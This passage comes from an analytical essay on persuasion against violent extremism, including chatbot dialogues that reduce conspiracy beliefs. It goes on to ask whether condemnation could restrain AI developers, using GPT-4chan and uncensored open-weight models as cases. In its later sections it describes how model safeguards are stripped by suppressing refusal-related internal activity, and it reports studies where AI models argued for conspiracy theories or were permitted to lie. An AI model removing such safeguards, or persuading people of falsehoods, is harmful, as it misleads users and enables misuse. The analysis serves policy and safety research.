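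A game like this teaches people to distrust recruiters, whatever their cause. It could keep someone from becoming interested in a group, but it has less to offer a person who already believes the group's violence is right. Spotting manipulation in a made-up message is also easier than spotting it in a friend. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver acknowledge in *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions* that researchers still have a poor understanding of what makes such methods succeed outside the laboratory.

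### Reactance and the need for closure

Persuasion can also backfire by provoking reactance, a concept the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. Reactance is the unpleasant state people experience when a message seems to threaten their freedom, and they relieve it by reasserting that freedom. They may argue back, disparage the speaker or hold the disputed view more firmly than before. A recruit could therefore become more attached to a group after hearing a good argument against it.

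Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, expected this reaction among people with a high need for closure, who prefer almost any firm answer to ambiguity. Such people tend to settle on an answer quickly and stick to it. Earlier research on prisoners from Islamic State and the Tamil Tigers had linked the trait to support for suicide bombing. If the prediction is right, counter-narratives may harden the views of the people who most need persuading.

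The researchers recruited 886 American Muslims through a survey company. Nine groups each read one of three paragraphs criticising Islamist fighters, which the researchers attributed to the US government, an imam or a defector from Islamic State. The social version described ruined hospitals and murdered civilians. The political version called the fighters power-hungry liars who prey on lonely people. The religious version quoted verse 5:32 of the Qur'an, which compares killing one person to killing all of humanity. A tenth group read about political systems instead. Everyone then answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including whether they liked what Islamic State was doing and whether they would consider joining it.

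Taken together, the messages slightly reduced support (β = −0.107). β measures how strongly two things are related after allowing for factors such as age and education, with zero meaning no relation. The result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.043). Two of the nine messages did clearly better than the control text. Average support was 3.39 among readers of the control text, about 0.8 lower among readers of the defector's political message, and about 0.5 lower among readers of the imam's social message.

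The defector was the most effective speaker, as one would expect if people believe a critic who has given something up, but the government was nearly as effective. This result counts somewhat against the idea that the messenger matters most. The test was weak, though, because readers saw only a paragraph attributed to a defector and could not know what he had given up by leaving the group.

Religious messages had no significant effect overall. Long and Wilner would presumably have expected a stronger result, since they advise critics to argue from within the group's own tradition. But a single verse is much less of an argument than Dr Fadl's legal case against al-Qaeda. This verse also makes an exception for punishing "murder or mischief in the land", which a group can invoke if it claims to be punishing criminals.

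The messages reduced support less among people with a greater need for closure (β = 0.154 for the interaction). Bélanger and colleagues concluded that five of the nine messages, including all three religious ones but none of the political ones, had backfired among such people. They advised governments to refrain from counter-narratives, although by the end of the article they allow them "only after careful consideration".

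The data may not support even the softer advice. An interaction shows that a message affected some people differently from others, which can happen without the message increasing anyone's support for Islamic State. The coefficients for the imam's social message imply that it barely changed support among people with a fairly high need for closure. Those for the government's religious message do imply an increase. But every message was compared with the same control group of roughly 90 people, in which those with a high need for closure supported Islamic State slightly, though not significantly, less than the others did. If that difference arose by chance, it would have made several messages look harmful at once, and if it was real, people with a high need for closure were not at greater risk to begin with.

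The study's measure of the need for closure was also weak. It used only two statements, about enjoying a structured life and disliking unpredictable situations, and answers to them were only moderately correlated (0.41). Someone who simply likes routine and punctuality would score highly. The researchers also didn't measure anger or arguing back, so they proposed reactance to explain the pattern but did not observe it.

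It is unclear who took the survey. Average support for Islamic State was 3.03 out of 7, whereas the 2014 poll cited earlier found that only 3% to 5% of people in three Gulf states viewed the group favourably. If 5% of a sample answered 7 to everything and everyone else answered 1, the average would be 1.3. About 69% of the participants described themselves as white, 49% had completed a postgraduate degree, and support for Islamic State was higher among the better educated. The company may have recruited an unusual group of American Muslims, but it seems likelier that many people answered carelessly or claimed to be Muslim in order to take a paid survey. Their answers to the five questions were consistent with one another, which makes random clicking unlikely, but people who chose the same number for every question would also give consistent answers. These doubts weaken the evidence that the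 messages helped on average as much as they weaken the evidence that the messages backfired.

### Letting people make the argument themselves

If people resist being told what to think, it may help to have them come up with the counter-arguments themselves. Carthy and Sarma (2023), in *Countering Terrorist Narratives*, tested this on 150 undergraduates. The researchers wrote a story intended to make violence by Hamas seem legitimate. Some students then received ready-made arguments against it, while others came up with their own. Those who came up with their own were less inclined to accept the violence than those given ready-made ones.

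Carthy and Sarma had also given the students brain-teasers with a tempting wrong answer, to measure how carefully they think. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *How feasible is a counter-narrative in preventing radicalisation?*, the ready-made arguments backfired among the most reflective students, who found Hamas's violence more legitimate than if they had seen nothing. Bélanger and colleagues had reported a backfire among people who dislike uncertainty, who seem less likely to be careful thinkers. Perhaps both kinds of people dislike being lectured, for different reasons. But the 150 students were divided among several conditions, so a result about the most reflective of them could easily be chance.

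The students also had no stake in the story. Someone who loves a group may refuse to argue against it, or make the weakest case he can think of. It may work better to start from what he already believes, as the Yemeni clerics did when they asked prisoners to defend their views from the Qur'an. *Evaluating an Interactive Film on the Prevention of Political Radicalization* (2022) tested a milder version of this approach, using a film whose plot depends on how viewers respond to increasingly radical statements. In a randomised trial, the film immediately reduced radical attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations and radical intentions by 0.15.

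### A radio drama near the fighting

Unlike the studies of students and online panels, two field experiments took place in regions where jihadists recruit. *Challenging extremism* (Bélanger, Snook and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of counter-narratives among Sunni Muslims in the Middle East and North Africa. Rezarta Bilali ran the other experiment, the radio trial in Burkina Faso mentioned earlier, in Seno province, where al-Qaeda's affiliates and a home-grown group were active.

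The drama, Wuro Potal, is set in a fictional city with corrupt officials, few jobs, frequent attacks and a police force that people don't trust. One plot follows the consequences of extremist violence and another the benefits of working with the police. *'Voices for Peace' Impact Evaluation of a Radio Drama* (Bilali, 2019) reports that, among the 2,904 villagers in the trial, the drama reduced how far people thought violence was justified by about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 4, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Bilali calls the effect very small. There was little room for a bigger one because so few people justified violence to begin with, and the villages without the drama averaged 1.52.

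The drama had a larger effect on people's willingness to act against the militants. Listeners were more likely to say they would contact the authorities about a suspicious person, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, even though they trusted the police no more than before. This willingness corresponds to a later step in the theory, in which a group's neighbours stop protecting it.

Bilali also surveyed the listeners' friends and relatives and found no significant change among them. Listeners did not talk about extremism more often either. Bilali notes that the trial may understate the effect of a broadcast, because only selected villagers heard the episodes, so the drama could not influence a whole community together. But after 12 weeks of a drama that praises cooperation with the police, listeners could guess fairly easily which answers the researchers wanted. The final survey was within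 a month of the last session, and nobody checked whether listeners actually reported anyone.

### Conversations with AI

The largest and most consistent changes of mind have come from chatbots, though mostly on a different subject. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had failed because they were too general. Two people may believe for different reasons that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. A leaflet will address only some of those reasons, while a chatbot can respond to the ones each believer gives.

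In two experiments, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then spent about eight minutes in a written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to change participants' minds about the theory. The others, the control group, discussed an unrelated topic with it. Compared with the control group, the first group's confidence fell by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second (1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations). The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found that the effect had not faded significantly. People who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview changed less, by about 6 points.

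In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature of the conversation at a time to find the cause.

| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
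| 1 | Warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One message tailored to the person's reasons | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI relied more on stories and on appeals about the harm that conspiracy theories do. In an analysis that pooled three experiments, people with fairly low trust in AI still moved by almost 11 points, so the effect did not depend on liking the messenger.

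These results count against a simple version of reactance theory. Neither a warning that a machine was about to try to change people's minds nor a debate made a clear difference, though the theory predicts that both should provoke resistance. The groups were so small that the first experiment could reliably detect only the loss of more than half the effect, so some resistance may have gone unnoticed. Still, the results support Kamolnick's preference for detailed citations that a recruit can check. They also suggest that a paragraph from an imam might achieve little because it addresses none of the reader's own reasons.

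A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, whereas a justification for violence is a claim about what is allowed, but the two often come together. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 called his manifesto "The Great Replacement", after the theory that elites (Jews, in some versions) are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. Someone who stops believing this theory loses his reason to think he is defending anyone, though he may still hate immigrants.

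*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a January 2025 experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some of them discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, and their belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a control group that talked about working from home. A third group read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no argument against it, and their belief fell by about 4 points more than in the control group.

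About half of the immediate change remained a month later among the 896 people who returned. The conversation did not improve feelings towards Jews overall, but it improved them by about 7 points out of 100 among the 266 participants who had disliked Jews at the start. The effect on belief was smaller among those who believed the most antisemitic theories. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study.

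Militants can use chatbots too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory than after one that debunked it. When the researchers allowed the models to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. A later correction undid the damage, but a correction can only help a recruit who is willing to hear it. People in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas someone absorbed in a violent movement may end the conversation after the first reply.

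### From a survey answer to an attack

One of these experiments did measure support for violence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited 472 people in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points, even though few facts were available. Among the people recruited after Kirk's death, it did not change support for political violence, which was already so close to the bottom of the scale that it had almost no room to fall.

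The same difficulty would affect nearly any experiment on the general public. Suppose one believer in 100,000 would ever carry out an attack. A study of 2,000 believers would then have about a 2% chance of including one such person. The study measures the effect on people who were never going to attack, so we have to assume that an attacker would respond as they do.

There are reasons to doubt that assumption. Conversations changed the most antisemitic participants less than others, and the celebrity videos in Nigeria had no significant effect on the more hateful half of users. Costello and colleagues, however, found that people who were surest of their conspiracy theory changed their beliefs about as much as others. So did those whose friends and family shared it, as far as the data could show. But an armed group might shoot a member for changing his mind, a risk that people whose friends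 share their conspiracy theory are unlikely to face.

Carthy and colleagues also caution that the feelings leading people towards radical beliefs do not predict violent intentions. An experiment could greatly reduce average hostility without preventing an attack, or it could prevent one by changing a single person whose answers barely affect the average.

Researchers can still measure behaviour that is closer to an attack than answers to a questionnaire are. A trial like Bilali's could count the reports that security forces receive from each village, or the people who ask for help getting a relative out of an armed group. Both measures would test whether a group was losing the support it depends on, but collecting the data would be dangerous where militants kill informers.

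## What would have to hold for AI developers

Like violent groups, AI developers sometimes want to do things that other people oppose. They argue that those things are right, and they need help from people who could come to disagree. The comparison is limited to this mechanism and implies nothing about developers' morals, since developing AI is lawful and many people value the results.

Nobody seems to have applied deterrence by delegitimization to AI developers. The closest attempt is probably Wilner's 2024 chapter in Ouellet and colleagues' volume, which extends the theory to governments and groups that spread disinformation. Wilner calls this speculative. He suggests that allied governments agree on norms, write them into an international agreement, and threaten to punish the few who still break them. He also recommends ridiculing hypocrites, such as a ruler who claims to oppose corruption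 but hides money abroad. Wilner mentions the taboos against using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but those mainly restrain governments, which are few and easy to identify.

The theory's record against violent groups suggests seven conditions that would have to hold for AI developers:

1. They rely on a justification that critics can dispute.
2. Critics condemn a narrow act that people can recognise, such as releasing a model above a stated danger threshold.
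3. The developers' own audience trusts the messenger.
4. The developers need something from that audience, such as staff, money, computing power, hosting or users.
5. Outsiders can see the act and tell who did it.
6. A developer who holds back escapes condemnation, and preferably gains something.
7. The criticism persuades enough of the developers who are able to do it.

Large AI companies and people who modify downloadable models at home meet these conditions to very different degrees.

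### The reasons developers give

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives three reasons for not stopping or pausing AI development: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safety was impossible.

The claim about safety is the easiest to dispute, because evidence could count against it and Amodei has already said what should follow if it did. A critic with good evidence could argue from Anthropic's own reasoning, as Long and Wilner recommend. The claim about benefits is harder to dispute. Amodei hopes AI will advance medicine and science and reduce poverty, and a critic can object to one dangerous release without denying any of that.

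The claim about rivals is hard to refute by argument because it is a prediction about what others will do, and each new release by a rival seems to confirm it. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released a model called Ergo and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). To talk Amazon out of such a release, a critic would have to show that Chinese companies would hold back too, or that American restraint was worthwhile even if they didn't.

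Ergo is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and its developer cannot in practice recall it. Defenders of open-weight models often argue that openness spreads power. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2024 that it keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) quotes a similar statement from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages which developers use to train models. Common Crawl wants to "democratize the data so everyone, not just big companies" can do research. Many people outside the industry are also concerned about concentrated power. If a large AI company argues against open-weight models, its opponents can easily accuse it of defending a monopoly.

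### An act that people can recognise

"Reckless AI development" would be a poor thing to condemn, because every developer can think the phrase describes somebody else. Releasing the weights of a model above a danger threshold would be a much better choice. A release happens in public on a particular day, and a developer can avoid the condemnation by keeping the weights private. Critics would then be attacking an act rather than a company, the distinction Sawyer drew for al-Qaeda.

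The threshold would be hard to set. Suppose critics chose "gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon". Someone would have to test the model, and developers would have to accept the test. The testers would also have to switch off the model's safeguards, which are mostly training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. An open-weight model's refusal of dangerous requests is therefore very weak evidence of what people will be able to do with it.

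Shared norms for open-weight models are still weak. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The documentation for about a quarter of them had no safety-specific information. Most came with standard licences, often permissive ones, that set no norms for use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), however, finds that licences with acceptable-use policies account for a growing share of downloads. Both findings can be true because the first study counted models and the second counted downloads. But acceptable-use policies restrict what users may do with a model, and the act in question here is the developer's decision to release it.

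Outsiders can see what a company releases but little of what happens inside it, and the public can't condemn a training run it doesn't know about. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Amodei's remedy is to have independent evaluators work inside companies with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun doing.

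Breaches of some proposed limits would be hard to recognise even from inside a company. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, but two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model had exceeded such a limit. Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one is easier to check, because an evaluator mainly needs access to the company's records to compare dates.

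### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 AI researchers publicly condemned the release of a single language model, GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had made it by further training GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous website 4chan where many users post racist and misogynist abuse. Andrey Kurenkov reports in The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, that bots using GPT-4chan posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. Kilcher then put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

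KCramer began *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, by asking why Kilcher had let the model post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, saw nothing wrong with training and testing such a model but thought it should not be freely available. She suggested that researchers apply for access, as they do for sensitive medical data. Kilcher asked her for a concrete example of harm that other free models, or a simple database of swear words, could not have caused. His question is a small developer's version of the argument that rivals will build it anyway. According to Fortune (2022), Kilcher admitted that the model was "quite vile" but said it had started a discussion about how bots interact with people.

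Hugging Face's chief executive called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but at first the company disabled only the model's browser demo and kept the model itself available. It was already working on a way to restrict access to models, and it rushed the feature out after several users replied that leaving GPT-4chan open in the meantime made no sense. Soon afterwards it disabled access to the model. By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, and one user had posted copies of the files on GitHub and the Internet Archive.

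On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. They accepted that researchers can have good reasons to train a model on hateful text, and condemned only the act of deploying this one.

Kilcher did not back down. He called the project a prank and wrote that "AI Ethics people" were "just mad I Rick rolled them". His video had about 143,000 views and 6,600 likes by the time Kurenkov wrote, and his audience seems to have liked it. Kurenkov suspected that part of the appeal was being admired as a rebel, in which case condemnation may have rewarded him.

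The statement could not have caused Hugging Face to disable the model, because the company had already done so. Earlier criticism probably contributed, since the company changed its policy after users objected on its website. A company that hosts AI researchers' work needs their goodwill, whereas Kilcher needed his viewers. Vee similarly notes that most signatories worked at established institutions such as Stanford and Microsoft, but they were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who use free tools at home. She asks whether an "AI community" exists at all.

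Some people who agreed with the norm disliked this way of enforcing it. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, who opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but said that a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages for speaking out, and Kilcher condemned them.

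Kilcher might have accepted some restrictions before he released the model. He contacted Hugging Face beforehand, and an employee later said the company should probably have asked him to wait until it had stronger protections. Nobody tried a private request, but one from a host he had chosen to consult might have had a better chance than a public letter from people he enjoyed provoking. That would fit the experiments on reactance.

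The affair did not stop imitators. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the developer v2ray announced two newer models trained on 4chan posts and complained that nobody had made a serious successor for a long time. The criticism may have deterred people, or few may have been interested. v2ray left /pol/ out of the training data and asked users to moderate the models' output before posting it. Another successor, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, is available only to verified researchers, institutions and safety teams, much as Oakden-Rayner had recommended. Perhaps a norm was forming, though Hugging Face's introduction of an easy way to restrict access may have helped more.

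Neither of these developers claimed to be serving a great cause. The first called 4chan a good source of data and said it was "fun" to talk to an AI version of it. Critics have less to refute here than with a suicide bomber, who has to believe that the bombing is right. Someone who builds a chatbot for fun only has to believe that it isn't seriously wrong.

### Models without safeguards

Since then people have removed the safeguards from thousands of open-weight models. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models that someone had modified to stop them refusing harmful requests. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, they found 3,471 modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, which other users had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. An AI model classified the models and nobody checked its accuracy, so the totals are approximate.

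One common method of removing a model's safeguards is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppress it. This took some expertise until late 2025, when a free tool called Heretic reduced it to a single command. The number of new original modified models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious users. Skill now matters less because users can run one command or download a model someone else has modified.

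These developers depend on very little that critics could take away. Garcia and colleagues identified at least 1,055 accounts that produced original models, and 61% of them had published only one. They need no investors and hardly any staff. About 41% of the models and copies have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card.

People who make uncensored models need somewhere to post them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, and found that the site had flagged only 16.5% of them under its content policy. The flag labelled a model as unsuitable for some audiences but did not remove it. The models averaged about 15,000 downloads each.

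Those downloads suggest that the modifiers' audience wants what critics would condemn. Delegitimization faced the same problem when some Palestinian groups gained supporters by bombing Israelis. There is also a commercial incentive to modify models. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that rarely refuses anything, and others then posted 73 repackaged copies of it.

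Responsibility is also easy to pass on. Typically, a company such as Meta or Alibaba trains a model with safeguards, one pseudonymous user removes them, another compresses the model, and someone else builds it into an application. Garcia and colleagues classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications they found as explicitly malicious, designed for purposes such as fraud or making malware. The person who compressed the model can say that it has many harmless uses, and most of the applications might be harmless. Vee raised the same question of responsibility about GPT-4chan, which depended on people who had collected 4chan posts for research and on others who had built and shared the original model.

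Persuading someone to delete an uncensored model they made achieves little once others have copied it. Garcia and colleagues think the copying stage is the bottleneck, because three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. One of the three is a general service that had converted more than 26,000 models, only a small share of them uncensored, so its owner could stop converting uncensored models without giving up much. Another takes requests from the public, and uncensored models make up about 80% of its output, so its owner would have to give up most of what it offers. If all three stopped, some of the more than 1,000 other accounts that make copies would probably replace them, though perhaps not quickly.

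### Who could persuade a large company

Large companies are more vulnerable to criticism because they compete for staff and customers. Amodei describes using this deliberately, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this.

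This is one chief executive's account of a strategy he believes in, and he gives no measurements. It is still a plausible example of a developer changing its behaviour to keep an audience it needs. The strategy works through rewards as well as criticism, because a company that copies the practice may win back some of the recruits. But it puts pressure only on companies that want the same recruits, so it would not affect a hobbyist who removes safeguards and isn't hiring.

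Amodei acknowledges that the strategy has a drawback. Anthropic has more influence over other companies if it is ahead of them, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. By contrast, a cleric who condemns suicide bombing can get militants' attention without taking part in the violence.

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies and governments to slow AI development, and at the end of November he proposed legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. He heads a leading developer, which makes him an insider like the recanting militants. They seem to have persuaded comrades who had ignored outside clerics. He can also point to sacrifices, since VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks.

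Many people distrust Amodei anyway. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that big companies can afford to comply but the many small firms that build custom models can't. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to the September essay by observing that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

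Someone who can't judge the technical arguments may distrust Amodei as a recruit might distrust a government cleric. They may suspect that he would propose these rules even if AI were fairly safe, since the rules could protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Open-weight developers might more readily trust someone who had made a popular open-weight model and decided not to release the next one.

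The capture charge doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Safety advocates worry about small models because people can download and customise them, so exempting those models would leave part of the problem unaddressed. Sacks also isn't neutral. He told CBS News that worries about AI were "becoming a panic", and the title of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* gives his view of who is responsible.

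Employees may be more credible than chief executives. But in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 public statement, 267 of the 1,134 AI company employees listed signed anonymously.

So far, governments and markets have given developers little reward for holding back. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that delays a model may also lose customers to competitors that release theirs sooner.

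Critics can also remove the incentive. People who think nobody should build powerful AI will condemn Anthropic whether or not it delays its next model, so their condemnation gives it no reason to delay.

### The arithmetic of holdouts

Even criticism that persuades most developers may not keep a dangerous model off the internet. Suppose $n$ developers are able to build and release such a model, and each refrains with probability $p$. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all of them refrain is

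$$p^n.$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is 0.59 for five developers but only 0.12 for 20. As an example of a large, scattered group, the last row below uses the 1,055 accounts that Garcia and colleagues found.

| Able developers | Each refrains with probability 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1,055 | almost 0 | 0.00002 | 0.35 |

For even a 50% chance that all 20 developers refrain, each would have to refrain with a probability of about 97%. No campaign against terrorism has been shown to have an effect close to that large.

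The 0.12 figure assumes that the 20 developers decide independently. If they instead all follow the same norm, which has a 90% chance of taking hold, and all release the model if it doesn't, each developer still refrains with probability 0.9, but the chance that all of them refrain rises from 0.12 to 0.9. Developers who hire from the same universities and read the same research may behave somewhat like this. A few who dislike those institutions may be more likely to release a model because the others have agreed not to.

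Each developer's decision also depends on what he expects the others to do. A developer who believes that one of the other 19 will release the model anyway has less reason to hold back, even if he thinks the release would be wrong. This belief may well be correct, because the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead. Critics would then have to persuade developers that holding back does some good even if not all of them do it.

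Deterring most terrorist groups usually reduces the harm, even if a few still attack. If 20 groups would each carry out one attack and critics deter 18 of them, the public suffers two attacks instead of 20. But if 18 of 20 developers decline to release a model and one of the others releases something equally capable, everyone in the world can download it. Releases by the other 19 would then add little to the danger.

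This reasoning applies to dangers that a single release creates, but other dangers grow with the number of developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer who trains a certain kind of powerful model has an independent 1% chance of disastrously losing control of it. With 20 developers, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. If 18 of them refrain, the chance falls to about 2%. Persuading most developers is then very worthwhile, much as persuading most terrorist groups is.

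Partial restraint can also delay a release. Suppose each of 20 developers has a 5% chance of releasing the dangerous model in any given month. On average, the first release comes after about a month and a half. If critics persuade 18 of them never to release it, the average wait rises to about ten months.

The value of the extra months depends on how people use them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. They can work on the problem before everybody has a model capable of finding such attacks. They may not have long, since the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than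 a year behind the leading closed ones and said the gap had shortened.

Delay only postpones the harm unless someone uses the time to repair software, prepare defences or improve safety methods. It can make matters worse if careful developers hold back and less careful ones overtake them.

### Law, computing supply and legitimacy

The holdout problem is the main argument for restricting AI development by law. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A government that can inspect companies and block a release doesn't need to persuade every company that the release is wrong. A law can also define the threshold and give inspectors the right to see what happens inside companies. It weakens the excuse about rivals because it also restrains a company's domestic competitors.

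Governments can also restrict the supply of computing power. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which few companies make. A developer without enough of them cannot train the model, whatever he believes about it. Amodei supports keeping American export controls on chips.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, the United States had passed no new laws in response. He had expected politics to be slow, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. An American law would also have limited force abroad. In late October 2026 the Paris company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Models from the Chinese company Alibaba are among the most popular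 starting points for people who remove safeguards. For that reason Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

Limits on the supply of computing power can restrain the companies that train large models, but they do little to stop someone from modifying a small one on a home computer. To prevent that, a government would have to stop the original developer from releasing the weights. Once the weights are public, the government can still pressure the websites and the few busy accounts that distribute modified copies. Garcia and colleagues expect changes to these distribution channels to affect availability more than action against individual producers would. Copies would still remain on private computers and on sites in other countries.

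Legitimacy helps with several of these problems even if it can't replace the law. Legislators are more likely to pass a rule that voters and engineers think is fair. Employees are more likely to report a company that breaks it, and a website is more likely to remove a model without waiting for a court order. If 18 of 20 companies comply because they agree with the rule, inspectors can spend most of their time on the companies they have reason to suspect. Wilner proposes the same order for disinformation, first establishing a shared norm and then punishing the few who still break it.

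The accusation of regulatory capture could therefore do damage even after a law passed. Open-weight developers already believe that openness keeps power out of a few companies' hands. If they thought Anthropic and OpenAI had written the rules to protect themselves, many would see evading the rules as a public service.
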